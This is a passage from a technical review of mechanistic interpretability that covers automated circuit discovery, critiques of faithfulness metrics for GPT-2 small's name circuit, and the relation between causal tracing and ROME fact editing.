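$$w_{u \to v} \approx (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

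Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the original and second prompts. Suppose blending makes all three units of the snow-detector network rise together from 0 to 1. At a level $\alpha$, the exact formula for that network gives a gradient of $\alpha - \alpha^2$ for each snow detector. This is 0 at the original prompt, where $\alpha = 1$, but its average over the range is 1/6, the detector's Shapley value. With five steps, the average is (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0)/5 = 0.16, which is close to 1/6. Hanna and colleagues also use five steps, so the correction adds little computation. However, activations in a real network don't rise in such an orderly way.

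The uncorrected estimate produced completely unfaithful circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it underestimated the importance of the edge from the input to the first layer of neurons. The corrected estimate avoided this problem. But on the name task, both estimates levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by exact patching soon exceeded 0.8. A later estimate, RelP, changes the backward pass itself.

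Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a method by how many components its circuit shares with one found by hand. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and naming an object's category overlapped by 58 per cent. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

### Pruning by optimisation

Scoring edges separately ignores their interactions. Another family of methods adjusts all the edges together. Each edge $e$ gets a mask value $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and the component it enters receives the mixture $m_e z_u + (1 - m_e) z'_u$. A typical objective is to minimise

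$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C_m) + \lambda\sum_e m_e$$

where $C_m$ is the masked model and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping an edge. The model's own parameters stay fixed. After training, the mask values are rounded to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

Mask methods can give much smaller circuits. For the name task, Zhang and colleagues looked for each method's smallest circuit that kept at least 85 per cent of the logit difference on validation prompts. Edge Pruning, a mask method, needed 256 to 268 edges, while their version of integrated gradients needed 6,498.

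The method needs a new round of training for every behaviour and a lot of memory for bigger models. The penalty on edges, which keeps the circuit small, also tends to remove spare components. A flexible search may also assemble a circuit that the model does not use. As a control, Conmy and colleagues tested an older mask method on a "reset" network. The method could partly fit that network too, especially when it replaced missing activations with zeros.

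### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These comparisons used different tasks and tests, which made it hard to tell which method was better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common benchmark that covers the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions in four language models. It tests circuits of many sizes and computes two scores from the faithfulness ratio $f$:

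$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges. CPR is higher when the circuits perform the task better. CMD measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best.

The table combines the original results with those of a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The last column shows results on difficult school science questions.

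| Method | CMD, names, GPT-2 small | CPR, names, GPT-2 small | CMD, science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | not given | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Mask training (UGS) | 0.03 | not given | not run |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | not run |
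| Selection by stable signs | 0.02 | 1.89 | not run |

As of November 2025, the strongest entries built on gradient estimates. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from three such estimates and a mask method. The last entry discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples, then chooses edges by solving a formal optimisation problem. Arad and colleagues report that the ensemble did especially well on CPR and the last entry on CMD.

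A CPR of 2.43 indicates good performance but a poor explanation of the model. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so circuits that average well above 1 prefer the right name more strongly than the model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out negative heads. CMD is therefore the better measure of how well a circuit explains the model's behavior.

CMD has its own weakness, because large circuits dominate the integral. A method whose circuits did nothing up to 1 per cent of the edges, and matched the model perfectly from 2 per cent upwards, would score about 0.015, which is nearly perfect. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is already some 320 edges, so a method can get such a score without finding any circuit that a person could easily read.

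Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known name circuit, which let them measure how often a method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. The best gradient method scored 0.81, while exact patching of single edges scored only 0.28. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may have lowered its score. They also suggest interactions between edges as a possible reason.

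### Learning to search

All of these methods start again for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one program to search for circuits in general. The program starts with the 3,000 edges that integrated gradients rank highest. At each step it can remove up to 30 edges, remove all the edges leaving one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

$$\Phi = a\Big(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\Big) - \lambda\max(0,\, \tau - f)$$

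where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ is faithfulness measured by KL divergence, $\tau$ is the target, and $a$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Removing edges earns a reward until faithfulness drops below the target, when a heavy penalty begins.

Khadka trained the program on 12 variants of three behaviours, including the name task, and then tried it on seven others without further training. It found a circuit of 628 edges for predicting gendered pronouns, with a faithfulness of 0.997. On a simple syllogism it kept 1,175 edges and reached a faithfulness of only 0.826, but brief extra training cut the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92. The table compares the methods at a target of 0.9, and its pronoun and syllogism results include the extra training.

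| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (runs of the model) | Integrated gradients: edges | MechRL: edges (runs of the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Later year | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | target missed with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |

Once trained, MechRL needs fewer runs than ACDC, but training took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training took roughly 40,000 more per behaviour. Its circuits are also larger than ACDC's. MechRL does provide evidence that skill at finding circuits can carry over from one behaviour to another, because programs trained from scratch on the new behaviours mostly ended up with larger circuits, despite training for more than twice as long.

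The program also corrected some mistakes in the gradient ranking. Choosing edges by rank alone would have excluded 30 to 50 per cent of the edges it kept from a circuit of the same size, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. The circuits contained most of the components that earlier researchers had named, including 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. This overlap is weaker evidence, since a circuit with hundreds of edges will include many of the model's 144 heads anyway.

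The program cannot recover an edge outside the top 3,000 in the initial ranking. Khadka had to exclude induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit for it appeared only within roughly the top 16,000 edges, about half of the model's edges.

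## Retesting the name circuit

Both the name circuit, which Wang and colleagues found by hand, and the circuits found by automated search rely on tests of faithfulness. In these tests, the name circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Other researchers have since repeated the test with different replacements, looked separately at the prompts the model gets wrong, and compared circuits of equal size. Their results cast more doubt on the 87 per cent score than on the heads in the circuit.

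### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions that researchers must make to run a circuit alone, including whether to replace whole heads or single edges, what values to replace them with, and whether to treat each position in the sentence separately. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

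They then varied the choices for the name circuit. The original test had replaced whole heads with their averages over three-name prompts. Replacing single edges gave much higher scores. Taking values from one other prompt instead of an average lowered the scores, as did ignoring the distinction between positions. Some combinations scored below 0, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name, and others scored above 100 per cent. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, which replaces single edges and distinguishes between positions, had a median well over 100 per cent, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does.

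The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98 per cent. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average to 538. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure on the real data too. Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided also help to explain why Miller and colleagues saw scores of tens of thousands of per cent on single prompts. Even the middle half of the prompts had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

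Miller and colleagues argue that part of this disagreement is legitimate, because the choice of replacement helps define the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its correct circuit is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. This edge belongs in the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information, but not if it is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit defined by zero replacement as the correct answer when they tested search methods that work by resampling, and the methods appeared to fail. When the correct answer was also defined by resampling, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

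The same reasoning applies to names. Zero ablation removes the mechanism that predicts a name should come next, so a circuit has to include that mechanism to pass. Replacing activations with averages over similar prompts leaves the mechanism in place and tests only the choice between the names. A researcher can defend a score by stating which of these it measures, but that doesn't explain why scores vary between prompts when the method stays the same.

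In the same month, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model. The name circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both failed on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely prefers the wrong name. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is only about 80 per cent, presumably because any other next word also counts as a failure there. If so, most of the model's failures are predictions of a word that is neither of the two names.

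An average over all prompts says almost nothing about errors this rare. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong:

$$A_{\text{right}} = P(\text{circuit and model agree} \mid \text{model is right}), \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = P(\text{circuit and model agree} \mid \text{model is wrong})$$

The circuit matches the model on a mistake only if it produces the same wrong answer. A circuit that always produced the right name would score 100 per cent on the first measure and 0 per cent on the second.

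| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation: model right | Mean ablation: model wrong | Resampling: model right | Resampling: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

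Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand agrees with the model on about 98.8 per cent of all prompts. A rule that always picks the right name would do slightly better, at 99.1 per cent. By these rates, the circuit makes roughly 630 mistakes in 100,000 prompts, but the model makes the same mistake in only about 134 of those cases. Resampling raises agreement on errors for every circuit in the table while lowering agreement on right answers. Some of that gain may be due to chance, since a circuit that errs more often will happen to match more of the model's errors.

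All three automated methods were trying to match the model's full set of next-word probabilities, including its mistakes, rather than simply looking for circuits that do the task well. A more plausible explanation for the circuits' poor agreement with the model on errors is that the prompts included too few of them, only 135 in 13,000. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC again with errors given half of the total weight, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. Errors were far more common in one setting from the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, where the model Gemma 2 answers hard science questions and got 38 per cent of the examples wrong. Even there, a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the right answers but only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

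The gap might also arise because a model's mistakes tend to have small margins, so any disturbance can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a right answer whose margin was the same size to within 0.1 logits. If small margins fully explained the gap, agreement should be about equal within these pairs. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand agreed with the model on 94.9 per cent of the right answers and 14.8 per cent of the wrong ones. A gap remained for every version of the name circuit they tested. The circuits therefore favour the right name when margins are small, which random disturbance alone would not produce.

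The control gives a different result on the hard science questions. There, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0 per cent of all right answers but only 46.7 per cent of the matched ones, compared with 54.9 per cent of the errors. Close calls therefore explained the whole gap, and matching reversed it. A circuit for completing Python documentation, found with integrated gradients, reproduced errors slightly better than right answers even before matching, at 69.4 and 65.6 per cent. A gap can also shrink because a circuit reproduces fewer right answers. For the hand-built documentation circuit, switching to resampling cut the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because agreement on right answers dropped from 77 to 47 per cent.

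### Sara, Courtney and the bone

If the circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistakes because it lacks certain components, adding them back should restore the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, and selected 63. They used gradients to find promising candidates, tested these with real ablations, and penalised additions that spoiled right answers.

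On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the mistakes, up from 14.2 per cent for the original circuit. Agreement on right answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more mistakes and 106 fewer right answers, so the overall rate of agreement hardly changed. Random additions with the same structure also helped, but far less, reproducing between 17 and 41 per cent of the mistakes, with a median of 29. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20 per cent.

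One of the recovered mistakes is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher. In Wang and colleagues' account, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and their circuit outputs "Sara", as expected.

The added heads bring in information about the object, here the bone. That changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney", so the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Zhang and colleagues tested this route on all 137 recovered mistakes by patching only the changed part of the S-inhibition heads' output into the queries of the original circuit's name movers. This produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

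To check the role of the object, they reran each prompt with "snack" in place of the object word, and patched in only what the added heads read from that word. The extended circuit now gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so in those cases the object was evidently acting through these heads. Nobody yet knows why "bone" has this effect and "snack" does not.

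Some mistakes involve a different route, in which five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the right name. This changes the keys that later heads use to find it. In one example, a name mover then picks up the right answer, "Katie", less strongly, while a negative name mover picks it up more strongly and lowers its score. Both changes favour the wrong name, "Vanessa". Patching in the altered keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes.

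This explains the failures in much more detail than a list of weights could, but it draws only on the 137 prompts that the extension fixed. The extension left 56 of the 225 mistakes unexplained, and the tracing covers one circuit on one task.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Automated methods often use faithfulness to decide which edges to keep, and researchers use it to decide which finished circuit to believe. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it picks the better of two circuits with the same number of components. They gave each circuit two numbers. Faithfulness, $F$, measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's on one set of 100 prompts. The yardstick, $Q$, is usually the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, right or wrong. If $B$ is the circuit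 with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the one with the lower, the score misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They always measured $Q$ with resampling, using values from three other prompts in turn. For $F$ they tried resampling, averages and zeros.

To exclude the effect of search methods at first, they took circuits from earlier research and replaced anywhere from a single component to three quarters of the circuit with components from outside it. They then compared pairs of these edited circuits. Afterwards they repeated this with circuits that four automated methods had found for four tasks: names, later years, Python documentation and acronyms.

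| Circuits compared | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, name task | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 2.8 points |
| Edited, later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% | 1.2 points |
| Edge attribution patching, four tasks | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| With integrated gradients, four tasks | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
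| ACDC, four tasks | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Mask training (Edge-SP), four tasks | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Automatically found circuits have misranking rates of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, but the last column shows that many of the misranked pairs are close to ties. On the name task, with 100 prompts and three replacements for each, one point of $Q$ is three runs out of 300. Because $F$ and $Q$ come from different prompts, some reversals will be due to chance. Large losses also occur among the edited circuits for the four tasks, where 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involve a loss of at least 5 points.

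With zeros as the replacement values, the score picks the wrong circuit on the later-year task 53.4 per cent of the time, up from 4.4 per cent and more often than a coin toss would. The circuit it picks is on average 25.5 points worse. On this task, $Q$ measures whether the circuit names a valid later year rather than whether it agrees with the model. The circuits and their $Q$ are the same across the columns, so the increase in wrong picks comes entirely from the replacement values used for $F$.

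Geng and colleagues also used InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to contain a specified mechanism, which lets researchers compare a circuit known to be correct with altered versions of it. In ten of these models, the known circuits gave the same answer as the full model at least 97 per cent of the time. With resampling, comparisons between a known circuit and an altered one gave the wrong result in 0 to 9.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With zeros instead, 72 per cent of comparisons were wrong for one model, and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 61 points worse.

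Even when a mechanism is built into a model, it is hard to say exactly which edges belong to it. InterpBench specifies the mechanism's components. For one model, it listed 30 edges, but reproducing the mechanism's output exactly required keeping all 587 outgoing edges of those components.

### Putting back the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components kept in a circuit still receive inputs from the components outside it, but those inputs have been replaced. One circuit may perform better than another with the replaced inputs even if it doesn't describe the intact model any better.

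To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the better circuit led by at least half a point and the misranking showed up on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored a random selection of the excluded connections to their values in the intact model, then recalculated both circuits' faithfulness. They tried up to ten selections at each of five levels, ranging from 5 to 80 per cent of the groups of connections. A success had to hold on the second set of prompts as well. At least one attempt succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

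A few replaced inputs can therefore decide which circuit scores higher. This includes 49 of the 50 cases that had gone wrong under resampling, where all the replacement values come from real prompts. The 96 is harder to interpret as a rate, because the search had up to 50 attempts at each pair and the better circuit led by only 3.4 points on average. It would help to know how often the same search could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score, since the restored values may give a circuit information it could not have computed.

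A more basic problem with using $Q$ as the standard is that it is itself measured under an intervention, since a circuit produces no output until something fills in for the rest of the network. When $F$ uses zeros and $Q$ uses resampling, a misranking means that the two interventions disagree, which the work of Miller and colleagues had already given reason to expect. Calling one of the circuits "better" assumes that resampling is the fairer test. The name task gives some support for this assumption, because $Q$ was 99 per cent for the published circuit and fell steadily to 48 per cent as Geng and colleagues replaced more of its edges. But they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without sharing its mechanism. When both measures use resampling, they differ mainly in what they count, and a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a large one can leave it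 unchanged.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

All these tests use a fixed set of prompts. Two studies from 2026 changed the prompts used to find a circuit, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears, other words follow, and then "A B C" returns, so the model should continue with "D". They varied the words in the sequences from rare to very common but kept the task the same. They ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and for a natural mixture, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

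The circuits differed by word frequency, and those for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models. But in the largest model, two circuits for different frequency bands shared 37 per cent of their combined edges on average, and two runs for the same band shared only 39 per cent. Since most of the difference appeared even when the frequency band stayed the same, it doesn't show that the models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms.

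Edges found for only one band were also useful for the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added one band's unique edges to the edges common to every condition, the largest model's accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping the model's internal activity between prompts from different bands also worked as well as swapping within a band. This is probably because the model has several equivalent routes and ACDC keeps only some of them. Small differences in the data can determine which ones it keeps.

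A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so the researchers checked theirs on small transformers built to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it answers from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The finding about word frequency therefore doesn't look like a failure of the test. However, it covers only one family of models, and a smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement only partly supported it. Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger in the repeat, but edges again transferred well between frequency bands.

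Wang and colleagues obtained their 87 per cent by keeping whole heads rather than particular edges, a choice that can affect the score. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because the test includes connections that the circuit leaves out. For the name circuit, though, testing by edges raised the score, so the looser test doesn't always give the higher result.

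### Several mechanisms in one circuit

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed tasks that a model solves in different ways. One mixture for Llama 3.1 8B was half arithmetic and half "entity binding" (questions about which object is in which box). They used integrated gradients to choose the top 5 per cent of edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
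|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture does well on both tasks, and a researcher could not tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. The combination is visible in its edges, of which 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 per cent only in the binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

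The same thing could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues varied four tasks while keeping the underlying rule, for example by using three people instead of two in the name task, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For the name task in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. In six, one circuit worked on both variants and the other only on its own, which could mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one does and more. In the remaining pair, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, which is better evidence for two separate mechanisms.

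Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They estimate the importance of every edge for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each group. This separated different tasks cleanly. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For subtler differences, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The sorting also relies on gradient estimates, so errors in those estimates carry over to the groups.

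The two studies are compatible, because both test circuits on other prompts and find that overlap is a poor substitute for this test. In the largest Pythia model, copying circuits from separate runs on the same frequency band shared only 39 per cent of their edges but worked equally well on each other's prompts. In the second study, the pairs of circuits that failed on each other's prompts had a median overlap of 45 per cent. The methods and circuit sizes differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but a researcher could not have told from either one whether the mechanism was the same.

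### Where the criticisms land

The dependence on ablation methods and the misrankings are problems with the faithfulness score, but much of the evidence about individual heads in the name circuit doesn't rely on that score. Wang and colleagues observed where the name movers attend and checked from their parameters that they copy names. Neither result changes when ablation uses zeros instead of averages. Automated circuits usually consist of only a list of edges and a faithfulness score, so if the score is unreliable, little else supports the list. The 75 copying circuits give another reason to doubt such lists, because most edges found for a single band did not reappear when ACDC ran again. The previous-token and induction heads behind the copying were much more stable, which suggests that an account of what the heads do is more reliable than an exact set of connections.

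The circuit misses some of the model's mistakes because its list of parts leaves out heads that influence the model's choice. But in the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues traced, the S-inhibition heads and name movers still do much what the original account says they do, only with altered inputs. The roles on the list therefore survived a test on prompts that the original circuit got wrong. The results on variants concern the circuit's scope, and a defender can answer them by claiming the circuit only for the kinds of sentence that Wang and colleagues used.

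A defender can also fairly say that the 26 heads were meant to explain how the model succeeds, and that adding 63 more to account for fewer than 1 per cent of prompts makes a worse summary. That is a good argument for a global explanation of the task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model answered "Courtney". On that prompt the original circuit answers "Sara", so importance weights calculated within it would explain a decision the model didn't make.

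## Where facts are traced and where they can be edited

The name circuit in GPT-2 small chooses between names already in the prompt. But to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model has to get "Seattle" from its parameters, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If researchers knew which parameters held a fact, they might be able to correct it if it was wrong or delete it if it was private. Facts are therefore a good practical test of importance weights. A layer with a high weight for the answer "Seattle" should be a good place to change that answer.

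### Corrupting the subject and restoring one layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known way to find such layers, called causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching that tests for sufficiency, with random noise in place of a second prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every token's list of numbers after every layer.
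2. Run it again, but add noise to the lists with which the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", enter the model. Without a clear subject, the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved list for one token at one layer. Let everything after it run as normal.
4. Measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

The importance weight for that token and layer is called the indirect effect:

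$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring only the layer 15 list for the subject's last token (the "le" in "Needle") brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. A second peak appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

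The restored list is a running sum, so it includes everything earlier layers added. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of only the neurons or only the attention heads. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring neurons in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention heads. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end.

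Individual facts can differ from this average. For the fact about who made "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A matrix $W$ in each layer turns the neurons' activations $k$ into the output $Wk$, which the layer adds to the running sum. ROME treats this matrix as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is the information stored under that key.

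To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short texts, which gives the key $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new output:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

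$C$ records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and it helps limit the change's effect on other keys. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. In a simple case where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is $(1, 0)$, a subject with the key $(0, 1)$ is unaffected, but one with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60 per cent of the change, so edits can spread to similar subjects.

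On 7,500 false statements, ROME always made the new answer more probable than the old one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was the more probable one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer did as well on the original statements but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, the location identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

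### Comparing the two fact by fact

Two averages can peak in the same layers even if tracing a particular fact says nothing about where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing and editing for 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

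$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}$$

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8 per cent.

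ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. That weakens the result, but tracing explained only slightly more on measures where ROME had more room for improvement. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3 per cent.

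Hase and colleagues then tried four other kinds of edit, in case tracing was a better guide to one of them. They also tried other editing methods, including retraining five adjacent layers, which matched the five layers they restored together during tracing. The table shows the share of variation in the rewrite score that each set of information explains.

| Aim of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: layer and tracing | Retraining five layers: layer alone | Retraining five layers: layer and tracing |
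|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Produce the answer given under noise | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the right answer | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen the right answer | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Force the right answer despite noise | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The largest gain from tracing, 3.2 points, came from the edit most similar to tracing, since the goal of both is to recover the right answer from a noisy subject. The results were much the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

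### Why an edit can work where the weight is low

Both findings can be right because an edit can override information without changing the layers that supplied it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 16 to 20 add 5 points to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris", and that layer 6 adds nothing. Tracing correctly gives layer 6 a weight of zero, because the weight measures what a layer contributed in the original run. An edit to layer 6 can still change the answer if it makes the layer add enough in favour of "Paris". If the layer now adds 12 points, the later layers still add their 5 for "Seattle", but "Paris" wins by 7.

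Hase and colleagues propose this explanation as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find it surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. If the hypothesis is correct, a successful edit is poor evidence that the trace found where the fact was stored, since an edit elsewhere might have worked too. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is where ROME works best on average.

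*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in blanks in a text instead of always writing from left to right. The correlation between layers' tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 for a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 for one called Dream. A faulty trace is unlikely to explain Dream's low correlation, because three ways of locating facts agreed closely in that model. Edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had faded, as the override explanation predicts.

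Tracing can still be better than choosing layers at random. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layer to edit with a variant of ROME in Gemma 3 12B. Random layers scored 0.709 overall, layers chosen by a causal method labelled CMA scored 0.751, and layers chosen from gradients scored 0.782. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, layers and words with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. But in the Llama models tested in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), tracing pointed to early layers, and editing those layers badly damaged the models' general abilities.

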